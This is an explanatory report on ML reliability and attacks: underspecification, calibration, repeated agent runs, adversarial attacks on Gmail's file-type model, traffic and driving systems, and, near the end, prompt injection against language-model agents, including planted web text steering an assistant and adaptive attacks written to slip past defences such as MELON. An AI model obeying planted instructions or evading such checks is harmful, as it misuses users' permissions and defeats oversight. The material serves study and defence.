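ResNet-50's overall accuracy would fall only from 75.9 to 75.3 percent if one image in 100 were heavily pixelated, but to 47.8 percent if half were. Laboratory tests can measure the model's accuracy on clean and on heavily pixelated images, but the share of images that are heavily pixelated has to come from records of actual use. The tests also leave out the rest of the system, such as a laser scanner that might detect a pedestrian the image classifier missed.

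### Equal test scores, different rules

Models trained in the same way can also differ in how well they handle changed conditions, as the ± figures in the table show. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 had the same design, training images and procedure. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the order of its training images. Their scores were nearly identical on the standard test but varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images. Random selection of the test images can't explain this, because with 50,000 images it would produce a variation of about 0.2 points, and the observed variation was 2.4 points.

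D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. The test cannot distinguish the rules these models have learned, and those rules may give different answers on other data.

They illustrate this with an epidemic model that has only two unknowns, β (the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start) and D (the number of days a person stays infectious). Early in an outbreak, almost everyone can still catch the disease, and infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. Researchers can therefore estimate β − 1/D from early case counts, but not β and D separately.

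Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. Setting β = 0.4 and D = 5 fits the data perfectly, and so does β = 0.25 and D = 20. If R = βD, the share of the population infected at the peak is

1 − (1 + ln R) / R

This gives 15 percent for the first pair of values and 48 percent for the second. More case counts from the same early weeks would not show which is right. The forecaster needs another kind of evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious. Without it, the answer depends on where the fitting algorithm started. A neural network has millions of unknowns instead of two.

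One of the group's medical cases gives an example of competing rules. A model predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from the level of creatinine in the blood. Hospitals usually measure creatinine in routine morning tests, and take extra samples at other times when staff are worried about a patient. A model can therefore use both the blood values and the timing of the tests to predict kidney injury. The rule based on timing may fail at a hospital with a different testing schedule.

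D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, using three network designs and five random seeds for each. On ordinary test data their scores lay between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale that rewards finding true cases without false alarms. The researchers then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and spread out, so the versions had relied on the hospital's routine to different degrees. Two versions that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients. (These were edits to old records. Whether hospital models keep working after installation is a question for trials and monitoring.)

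Choosing the copy with the highest standard accuracy does not ensure good accuracy on damaged images. For ResNet-50, the researchers found no clear correlation between the two, though a sample of 50 copies can rule out only a strong correlation. Accuracy on one kind of damage did not reliably predict accuracy on another either.

Underspecification differs from a shortcut that improves accuracy on the training data. In a study that D'Amour and colleagues cite, a skin-cancer model relied on ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink carried real information about the doctors' judgement, so the best-scoring model on those images had to use it. Every retrained copy would have shared that fault, so comparing copies would not have exposed it. When several rules fit the data equally well, comparing retrained copies does expose the problem, and developers may be able to fix it without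 losing accuracy. In a preliminary test, a kidney model trained without the time of day scored just as well on ordinary data.

### Warnings about unfamiliar inputs

A model that fails on unfamiliar inputs is less dangerous if it gives a warning first, most obviously by reporting low confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that answers with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time.

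A model that is well calibrated in familiar conditions may not remain so when conditions change. D'Amour's group compared two models that looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and differed only in their random seed. Their calibration was nearly identical on the four types of camera in the training data but markedly different on a fifth. A hospital using the fifth type could not have known from the results on the other four which model's confidence to trust.

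Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes. A model that is right 80 percent of the time and always reports 80 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show a user which answers to check. Researchers call the ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones discrimination, and measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

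In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured both properties for agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act, for example by changing a flight booking. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, and asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of open-ended research questions. GPT-5.5 has a discrimination score of 0.72 on the group's results page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which means that in more than a quarter of comparisons between a success and a failure, the agent was more confident in the failure.

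Novelty detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. One method trains several copies of a model and treats disagreement between them as a warning. The ResNet-50 copies offer some support for this, since two copies disagreed on 24.5 percent of standard images of the relevant objects and on 50.9 percent of ObjectNet images. But they agreed on the other 49 percent of ObjectNet images. Each copy was right on only about 26 percent, so both must have given the same wrong label on at least 23 percent, where the method would have given no warning.

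False alarms are another problem when novel inputs are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of ordinary images. Out of 100,000 images, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. Fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be real, so a car that stopped for every alarm would be unusable.

### A worked example of conformal prediction

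Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. For example, engineers could use a classifier's probabilities for each possible label of a road user to produce a set that contains the right label at least 90 percent of the time.

1. **Score some labelled images.** The engineers take nine images that the model did not train on. Each image's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. In order, the scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41 and 0.60.
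2. **Choose a threshold.** For n images, they multiply n + 1 by 0.9 and round up. With nine images this gives 9, so the threshold is the ninth score, 0.60.
3. **Build the set.** For a new image, they keep every label with a score of at most 0.60, which means a probability of at least 0.40. If the model gives "pedestrian" 0.50, "cyclist" 0.42 and "post" 0.08, the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and the car should allow for both.

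The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other nine, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The set misses the correct label only when that score is above all nine others, which happens with probability one in ten. This is true however good or bad the model is, but a poor model reaches 90 percent only with sets too large to be much use.

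The method assumes that the new image resembles the calibration images. Suppose the nine calibration images were taken in clear weather, and in fog the model gives the correct label a probability below 0.40 on three images in ten. The sets then contain the correct label only 70 percent of the time, and the calculation does not reveal this. Engineers could choose a new threshold using labelled images from fog, but they would have to know in advance that fog mattered.

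The guarantee is also an average over images. If 5 percent of images come from night driving, the prediction sets could be right on only 40 percent of those and still reach 90 percent overall, provided they were right on 92.6 percent of daytime images. The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well. With only nine calibration images, there is a 13 percent chance of getting a threshold that covers less than 80 percent of new images.

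Very low error rates require very large calibration sets, just as they require very long failure-free tests. To guarantee no more than one miss in a million, engineers need at least 999,999 labelled images. With fewer, the procedure can meet that guarantee only by including every possible label.

### Running the same task again

A language model can also behave differently when run twice on the same input, because it usually chooses each word partly at random. Rabanser and colleagues switched this randomness off where a model allowed it, but rounding errors can still make runs differ.

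An average success rate does not show this variation. Two agents could both succeed 60 percent of the time, one by always solving the same six tasks in ten and the other by having a 60 percent chance on every task in each run. Over five runs, the steady agent would solve 60 percent of the tasks in all five. The erratic agent would solve only about 8 percent (0.6⁵) in all five, but about 99 percent at least once.

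Current agents fall between these two. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 simulated business tasks 20 times each, and *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) ran 555 tasks in business software three times each.

| Benchmark | Model | Average success | Success on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, 20 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
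| *CRM-Agent-Bench*, 3 runs | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% |

Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks on every run and failed 106 on every run. On the other 160, its average success rate was about 60 percent. Even a perfect record on a task is weak evidence of reliability by the standards of safety engineering. Passing 20 runs out of 20 shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate on that task is below about 14 percent.

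A model's overall pass rate can stay the same between runs while its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench*, GPT-5 mini, working from screen images, passed 52.5 percent of tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3 percent of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are more consistent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests models on long chains of software requests in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The leading models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower when measured by success on all five runs rather than average success, while the small GPT-5.4 mini scored 26.3 points lower. But Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. The tasks differ too much to say which result is more typical.

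Small early differences can grow over a long task. Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, put 739 questions to a company's working document-search assistant ten times each. The assistant found the right page in at least one of the ten runs for 69.4 percent of questions and in all ten for 50.9 percent. Of the pairs of runs that diverged, a fifth first differed in how many searches the assistant launched at the start. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) identifies ambiguous instructions as another cause of differences between runs, one that a user can at least partly remove.

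How much an agent's inconsistency matters depends on the system around it. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which ran each model five times on programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and all five times on 9. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 36 and 15. A programmer who can run several attempts and check them would do better with Claude Opus 5.5, but GPT-6 Astra's consistency matters more if the first attempt takes effect immediately.

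Models can also be tested by rewording a request instead of repeating it. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five versions of each task with the same meaning, and compared success on these with success on the original. Sensitivity to wording varied a lot between models, and the latest ones were modestly better. GPT-5.5's average success on τ-bench did not fall when the tasks were reworded. However, that average covers only the 26 τ-bench tasks that earlier checks had found free of errors, so each task counts for almost 4 percentage points, and gains on some tasks could have offset losses on others.

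### Are language models becoming reliable enough?

In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report from the US think tank New Lines Institute, Carchidi (2026) argues that language models are not on course for safety-critical use. Carchidi claims that higher benchmark scores have not brought guarantees, that the scores are unstable, and that they transfer poorly to real work.

The best evidence for the first claim comes from tests on a block-stacking puzzle. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, solved 97.8 percent of the standard problems but only 23.6 percent of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all of them. The comparison is fair for block stacking, but such a planner needs someone to write the problem in formal terms, which nobody can do for a street full of pedestrians. Carchidi accepts this trade-off and recommends funding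 research on systems that combine the two approaches.

As evidence that scores are unstable, Carchidi cites an experiment in which GPT-4o's accuracy on a general-knowledge test varied by up to 45.6 points depending on which character separated the examples in its instructions. GPT-5.5's result on reworded tasks suggests that newer models may be less fragile, though that result comes from a different and much smaller test.

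Carchidi goes too far in claiming there is "no indication" that research is moving in the direction needed. Rabanser's group found better calibration and fewer rule violations in recent models, and the leading models in *APIFlow-Bench* scored only slightly lower when they had to succeed every time. But Rabanser's group also found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months, and almost none on GAIA. Carchidi is right that these improvements don't guarantee reliability.

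How far models are from meeting safety standards depends on the task. SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, allows a function to fail at most once in every ten times it is needed. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed more often than that on business software, but benchmark designers deliberately choose hard tasks. Google DeepMind's exam instead uses easy questions and measures how often models get them right every time. The best score was 92.4 percent, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

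Narrow tasks look more promising. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 extracted information from technical datasheets and passed all 25 checks in every repeat. If those checks are a random sample of the work, 25 successes rule out failure rates above about 11 percent. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 different checks without an error, and repeats of the same 25 would not count.

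## Attack experiments on systems that contain learned components

In an attack experiment, researchers act as attackers and search for inputs that make a learned component fail. They look for the model's particular weaknesses, whereas ordinary changes, such as a hospital's new scanner or fog on a street, occur independently of those weaknesses. The more informative experiments also check whether the whole system fails when the component does.

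### Flaws in the code that joins models

Most published attacks target a single model on its own, but *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examines working products. The team, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, had full access to machine learning systems with millions of users. The paper describes the team's experience without naming the products or counting the flaws, so it shows that certain weaknesses exist but not how common they are.

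The team found that weaknesses often lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate did not fix them. Suppose a door-entry system has one model that checks whether the face at the camera is live and another that identifies the person. If the programmer forgot that the first model sometimes returns no answer, and the code treats a missing answer as a pass, a photograph of an employee may open the door. Improving the second model would not help, because it would only match the photograph to the employee more reliably.

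Some models receive input from other models. If the first model lets an invalid input through, the later ones process data they weren't designed to handle. Evtimov and colleagues report that an attacker who chooses such an input can compromise the entire system. Even an innocent but unusual input can make the later models and code behave unpredictably, which reveals information an attacker can use. In a driverless car, for example, a detector might mistake a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a bus for a real one. The path predictor would then receive data showing a pedestrian moving at 30 mph, which its training data probably never included.

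### Four security practices that are hard to apply

Security engineers have standard ways of dealing with flaws in ordinary software. The team found that four of them work poorly for learned components.

The most basic defence is to reject invalid input. A web form can reject a date with letters in it, but nobody has a precise definition of a valid camera image. A car should obey a real stop sign and ignore a picture of one on a billboard, yet the large image collections used for training do not label the two differently. Developers can train another model to screen the inputs, but they have less data to train it on. The standard collection of faked voice recordings held 18,000 utterances at the time, against more than 65,000 in a comparable collection for recognising speech. The screening model may also be vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

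Learned components also make independent testing harder. Many security experts want developers to publish their designs so that outsiders can find the flaws, but publishing a neural network's parameters gives attackers the most efficient known way to compute adversarial inputs. The developers whom the team observed preferred secrecy. Private testers can usually divide a program into small pieces and test each one, but they have to test a learned model as a whole.

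Engineers normally fix a flaw by sending out an update, but other code may depend on the old model's outputs. In some of the products, code used stored data that a model had produced. Engineers had to run the old model alongside the new one until the new one had produced enough data to replace it, and known weaknesses stayed open in the meantime. The team had more success leaving the model alone and adding separate defences around it, which engineers could change quickly.

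Software engineers share what they learn about flaws through a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw a number. Evtimov and colleagues recommend a similar database for failures of machine learning. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, consider what would happen if such failures received CVE numbers. The catalogue already covered programming mistakes in machine learning libraries, but not weaknesses in the learning methods themselves. When US rules tell federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean flaws with a CVE number. The staff who could act on a weakness may therefore never hear of it, even if researchers have discussed it for years. Even with a CVE number, staff could only limit the damage from adversarial inputs, because nobody has a patch that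 removes them.

### Raising the attacker's costs

Engineers can rarely make a system impossible to break, so they try to make breaking it take more effort than it is worth. Evtimov and colleagues argue that this principle, known as the work factor, should guide the defence of learned components. A good defence adds a lot of work for the attacker but little for the defender.

The team's attacks seldom worked the first time, even though the team knew every detail of the software and the models. They therefore suggest that a system should stop responding after several suspicious inputs. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but a limit of five attempts would cut this to under 10 percent. With ten accounts and five attempts on each, the probability would rise to 64 percent, so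 the limit helps only if accounts are hard to get. It also does nothing against an attacker who has an identical copy of the model and can make all the failed attempts on that copy.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on the kind of input. An attacker can change any pixel of an image uploaded to a cloud service, but has to make or project something physical if the image comes from a camera that the defender controls, which takes more skill or equipment. Objects that fool depth sensors are even more conspicuous and harder to manufacture. The team also noticed that physical objects fooled a model in some video frames but not others, so a label that keeps changing could serve as a warning.

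### A file-type model in Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete recent test of a working product, Gmail's defence against malicious attachments. Google, where most of the researchers worked, gave permission for the study.

Gmail checks attachments in stages because the most thorough scanners are too slow to run on every file. A quick check first looks for known malware. Software then identifies each file's type and sends the file to a specialist scanner, such as one for PDF documents. Magika, a neural network that Google has also released to the public, does part of this identification. It was more accurate than the older rules, and Google reported that it allowed 11 percent more files to reach specialist document scanners.

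Magika identifies file types and does not judge whether a file is dangerous, but if it mistakes a PDF for something else, the file may go to a scanner that cannot examine PDFs properly. An attacker then has to mislead only Magika, not the PDF scanner. Magika reads at most 1,536 bytes of any file, so changing a few bytes can greatly affect its output. Gmail was using the same parameters as the public version, so anyone could study an exact copy of the model.

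The researchers first attacked Magika without checking whether the altered files still worked. They used 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised, and could make it misidentify nearly all of them by changing ten bytes. They then took seven common types, including PDFs and Office documents, and allowed only changes that left a file usable. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90 percent of cases, and with more changes they succeeded every time.

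These rates are for Magika alone. The researchers tested the whole of Gmail with a single malicious PDF, which arrived in a second account that they controlled. This success had several conditions:

- The researchers picked a file that popular antivirus programs did not detect.
- They had to mislead older, rule-based file-type checks as well as Magika.
- They removed ".pdf" from the file's name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika's answer was.

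The missing file extension makes the attack less practical, since the recipient's computer may not identify the right program to open the file and the recipient may hesitate to try. The altered file did open normally on one version of Ubuntu Linux. Nasr and colleagues state that the PDF scanner would have caught the file without their changes, but they do not report sending the original file with only its extension removed. The test therefore shows that a malicious file could get through, but not how much Magika's misclassification contributed.

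### Making a public model less useful to attackers

Keeping a different, private model in Gmail, so that attackers cannot practise on an exact copy, gives limited protection. Nasr and colleagues tested this by retraining Magika from a new random seed. Attacks that changed ten bytes of a file and were prepared on one version worked on the other 35 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent on an exact copy. However, an attacker can train several substitute models and look for changes that mislead all of them. With enough substitutes, the success rate came close to its original level. When the network's design or the parts of the file it reads were also changed, the attack needed more computing power, but an attacker with plenty of it could still succeed.

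The researchers also trained a model on files they had already attacked. This made it more robust to small changes, but its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99 to 97 percent when they trained it against changes of 10 bytes, and to below 90 percent for 15 bytes. These error rates are too high for a service that scans billions of emails a day.

The defence that Google adopted scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one step of AES, a standard encryption method, and adds less than a millionth of a second per file. Models trained with different keys learn different patterns, so attacks prepared on one rarely work on another. The researchers simulated a well-resourced attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys. This attacker succeeded 20 percent of the time by changing 50 bytes.

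That is a large improvement, but the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of effort, as the researchers acknowledge. A person might notice 1,000 altered pixels in a photograph, but nobody looks at the bytes in an unused part of a document, so an attacker can change as many as the file allows. The defended model still made mistakes when the researchers changed a large number of bytes at random. The 20 percent is also a rate per file, and an attacker can send many files. If the attempts were independent, ten files would give an 89 percent chance of misleading the model at least once.

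The defence depends on keeping a key secret. Someone who stole the key and the model's parameters could attack the model as easily as before. But the defence does remove the advantage that attackers gained when Google published Magika, as the researchers intended.

### Overloading a chain of models

An attacker may only want to make a system answer too late, whatever the answer is. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attack on chains of models in which the first model decides how much work the others do.

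One of the systems Li and colleagues tested monitors traffic. A detector finds people and cars in each image, then sends the people to a face recogniser and the cars to a number-plate reader. Reading a plate takes about 32 times as much computation as recognising a face, so falsely detected cars add far more computation than the same number of falsely detected people. Earlier attacks tried to make the detector report as many objects as possible. Li and colleagues first worked out which branch used the most computation, then altered images slightly so that the detector reported objects that would be sent to that branch.

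When the researchers had full access to the models, this increased the computation per image by up to 2,407 times, compared with 117 times for the best earlier attack under the same limit on changes to the image. When they could not examine the detector and prepared the attack on a similar one, the increase was between 3.6 and 58 times. The delay did not always grow in proportion to the computation. A wildlife-monitoring system went from 0.02 to 8.8 seconds per image, but a smart-home system took only twice as long while doing 870 times as much computation, because a language model already accounted for most of its running time.

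These five systems contained untrained models, so the figures show what a system's structure makes possible, not how a finished product would behave. The researchers therefore built a second traffic system from fully trained models and added precautions that real operators use. The table shows the results for ten images.

| Condition | Images per second | Plate-reading jobs done | Jobs discarded |
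|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attacked, no precautions | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Attacked, with batching and a stricter detector | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attacked, with batching and a limited queue | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 |
| Attacked, with all three | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 |

Processing jobs in batches and raising the confidence the detector needed to report an object did not help much, because the attack produced false cars that the detector was confident about. Limiting the queue restored most of the speed, but only by discarding about 96 percent of the jobs. The queue cannot distinguish real cars from false ones, so if it discarded both at the same rate, the system would miss nearly all the real traffic while its speed looked almost normal.

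The researchers conclude that no precaution they tried restores normal operation, but their results are better when attacks are rare. With one altered image in 100, the system's speed fell by about half, from 0.66 to 0.32 images per second. Batching and a stricter detector together brought the speed back to 0.69, although the plate reader still did 806 jobs instead of 64.

The researchers altered the digital images directly on their own machines, so someone attacking a roadside camera this way would need access to its video feed. A service that accepts uploaded images is more exposed. Li and colleagues propose limiting the work that each branch accepts, which would at least make the overload visible, but they did not test this.

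Attackers can also combine a model's weaknesses with flaws in the software and hardware that run it. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, argue that such combinations can defeat a chain of protections that no single flaw could defeat. They calculated overall success rates of 57 to 77 percent for one combination by multiplying the success rates of its stages, without running the whole attack. One of the stage rates came from other people's experiments. Multiplying is correct only if the stages are independent, as with redundant safety components.

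### When the rest of the car absorbs the attack

In Gmail and the traffic system, one model's error caused problems in later parts of the system. In a car, the tracker and planner can instead correct such an error. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, using printed patterns that hide a stop sign from a detector.

In one experiment, researchers filmed altered signs outdoors from distances between 45 and 4 metres and measured how often each of four detectors found the sign. They then used these detection rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The best attack hid the sign 71 percent of the time, averaged over all distances. Even so, the simulated car stopped in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

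The attacks failed because they hid the sign best when it was far away and looked small, and the car could still stop if it detected the sign later. At 30 mph it needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres, one of the detectors still found the altered sign 90 percent of the time, and the tracker retained the detection after that.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking. The car now ran the stop sign in about 70 percent of tests on average, ranging from 10 to 100 percent depending on the detector and the speed. The earlier attacks had failed largely because their designers had considered only the detector rather than the whole car.

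The earlier attacks sometimes succeeded. One caused violations in up to half of the runs when the researchers made the car brake more gently and changed how quickly the tracker dropped an object. A patterned T-shirt that hides a pedestrian, taken from earlier research, led to a collision in 47 percent of simulated runs, and a redesigned version raised this to 82 percent.

The simulation may also have made the tracker look better than it is. If an attack hid the sign in 60 percent of frames at some distance, the simulator removed each detection at random with that probability. A tracker that forgets an object after six missed frames in a row would have less than a 5 percent chance (0.6⁶) of losing the sign in any given run of six frames. On a real road, misses tend to occur together, so the tracker could lose the sign more often than it did in the simulation.

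Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), largely the same group, later tested commercially available cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four popular models that show the driver the signs they recognise. Because the cars' own software is secret, they prepared three published attacks using two publicly available detectors, then tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, with three drives for each.

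In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, it hid a stop sign from the same model of car every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent for attacks moved from one research model to another. However, each combination was run only three times, and an attack that fails all three times could still have a success rate as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

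The researchers found a likely reason for some of the failures. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, and kept it in memory until they had driven past its position, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work during the whole approach. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, it has to work only once. If the approach consists of m independent periods, and the attack works in each with probability x, then

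chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, an attacker has a 3 percent chance of hiding a sign and a 97 percent chance of showing a false one. The memory that makes a car less likely to miss a stop sign also makes the car easier to trick with a fake one, which could cause it to brake without warning if it acts on the signs it recognises. Wang and colleagues applied similar formulas to their measurements of research models. For one pair of attacks, in which the attacker knew the model, they calculated success rates of 45 percent for hiding a sign and 88 percent for showing a false one. They did not try false signs on the four cars in the main test.

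Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without memory resisted all six attacks the researchers tried on it, and the car they fooled had memory. Differences between the cars' detectors probably matter at least as much.

The tests also took place in sunshine at 5 mph, the speed limit of the rooftop car park where the group worked. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to reach a sign 50 metres away, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. Hiding attacks might work better at normal speeds because the cameras would have less time to detect the sign. The results cover what appeared on the car's display, not whether the car braked.

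### Whether real attackers would use these methods

Most of these attacks depend on gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the model's error. Critics, including Apruzzese and colleagues in their 2023 paper "Real attackers don't compute gradients", object that criminals have easier options. Nasr and colleagues accept that there are very few known cases of anyone using gradients to harm a working product.

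Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, agree with the critics in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. They argue that conventional cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical, if the attacker can get into the computers. One method is to hide malicious code in a model file that other people download. More than 100 such files turned up on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024. Evtimov and colleagues likewise think crude attacks are more likely than sophisticated ones and just as hard to stop. They cite an experiment in which projected images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings made a car stop or leave its lane.

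Nasr and colleagues reply that the sophisticated attack made sense against Gmail, because disguising malware from a specialist scanner is slow, skilled work, whereas Magika was a small, publicly downloadable model with no special protection. They add that an attacker could avoid computing gradients by making random changes and keeping the ones that help. They assume this would work in much the same way, but do not report how much longer it would take.

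Their reply is only partly convincing. The experiment shows that a team of specialists could carry out the attack under conditions that made the file harder to open. It does not compare the effort involved with the effort of disguising malware in the usual way, so it cannot show which method a criminal would prefer.

The objection is about how likely an attack is, and it leaves the underlying weaknesses in place. Code that accepts invalid input will fail whether the attacker produced that input with a gradient, by trial and error or with a projector. The effort an attack takes, relative to the alternatives, can also change quickly. Google made Magika much easier to attack by publishing it, and harder again by adding a secret key. Under the work-factor argument, fooling Magika only has to take more effort than getting past the scanners behind it.

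## Attack experiments on language-model agents

A few ordinary sentences in an email or on a web page may be enough to attack a language-model agent. Some critics dismiss research on adversarial inputs because criminals don't compute gradients, but attacks on these agents don't require gradients.

### Instructions and data in the same text

An ordinary email program displays a message without following any instructions in it, because the program's own instructions come from its code. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of any email or web page as one text. It has no formal way to tell which parts are instructions and which are data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues explain in *AgentDojo* (2024).

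Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that a language model reads while doing a task for someone else. It differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get round the developer's rules. The attack is much more dangerous when the model has tools. A chatbot without tools that follows a stranger's instructions can only give a bad answer, but an agent acts with its user's permissions, so it may be able to read her files, send messages in her name or pay her bills. An attacker who gets the agent to read his text can misuse those permissions.

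For a harmless example, suppose Ana asks her assistant to look up the chess club's next meeting and put it in her calendar.

1. Somebody who can edit the club's web page adds a line telling AI assistants to create a Friday event called "Buy a cactus".
2. The assistant uses a tool to read the page. The software adds the whole page, including the planted line, to the text the model is working from.
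3. The model now has two instructions in front of it, one from Ana and one from the page, and treats both as part of its job.
4. It uses the calendar tool twice, once for the meeting and once for the cactus.
5. The calendar accepts both events because both requests come from Ana's account.

The web browser and the calendar worked correctly. If the assistant could also make payments, the same steps could send Ana's money to a stranger.

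### AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo to measure how often such attacks succeed. It simulates an office, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a list of attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The researchers paired every task with every goal in the same setting, which gave

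40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases

Ordinary code then checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because the planted text might fool it too.

Their best attack claimed that the model had to do another task before the user's. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7 percent of cases when the message addressed both the model and the user by name. Leaving the names out made little difference, but getting either one wrong cut the rate to about 23 percent. (The paper's introduction puts the rate for the best agents below 25 percent, which does not match these measurements.)

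The attack success rate depended heavily on the setting. It reached 92 percent in the Slack tasks, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read. In the travel tasks, one of the attacker's goals was to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email out the user's personal information. This never succeeded, often because the model did only half of it. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because a weak model may accept the attacker's instruction and then fail to carry it out. A low success rate therefore does not always mean that a model resists attacks.

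The most effective defence the researchers tried was a filter. Before reading any outside text, the model chooses the tools it needs for the user's task, and the software disables the rest. This cut the attack's success rate to 7.5 percent. However, in 17 percent of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. If all the remaining successes came from those cases, the attack worked in about 44 percent of them, so the model itself was probably almost as vulnerable to the attack as before. The filter would not have helped Ana, because her request requires the calendar tool.

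### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of AgentDojo's attacks use fixed wording, so a defence can do well by recognising that wording. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, ten for prompt injection and two for jailbreaks, against attackers who adapt to each defence.

The researchers used three automated attack methods. The first follows gradients, the second trains a language model by trial and error to write better attacks, and the third, automated search, repeatedly varies the most promising texts and keeps the improvements. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The table shows the results of automated search on eight of the defences against prompt injection.

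| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen the text with a separate model | Over 90% |
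| PIGuard | Screens the text with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

With AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the success rates had been as low as 1 percent for the first two defences and 2 percent for MetaSecAlign.

An attacker can adapt to a defence such as MELON, which relies on a planted instruction working whatever the user asked for. In Ana's case, MELON would run the assistant a second time, asking it only to summarise what the tools had returned. If the assistant tried to create the cactus event again, MELON would flag the page as containing an instruction. The researchers' search program, given a description of MELON, found planted texts that told the model to ignore them if it was only summarising. The second run then did not repeat the planted action, so MELON did not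 detect the attack.

On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants succeeded in every case. However, the human result is collective, because a scenario counted as broken if any one participant broke it.

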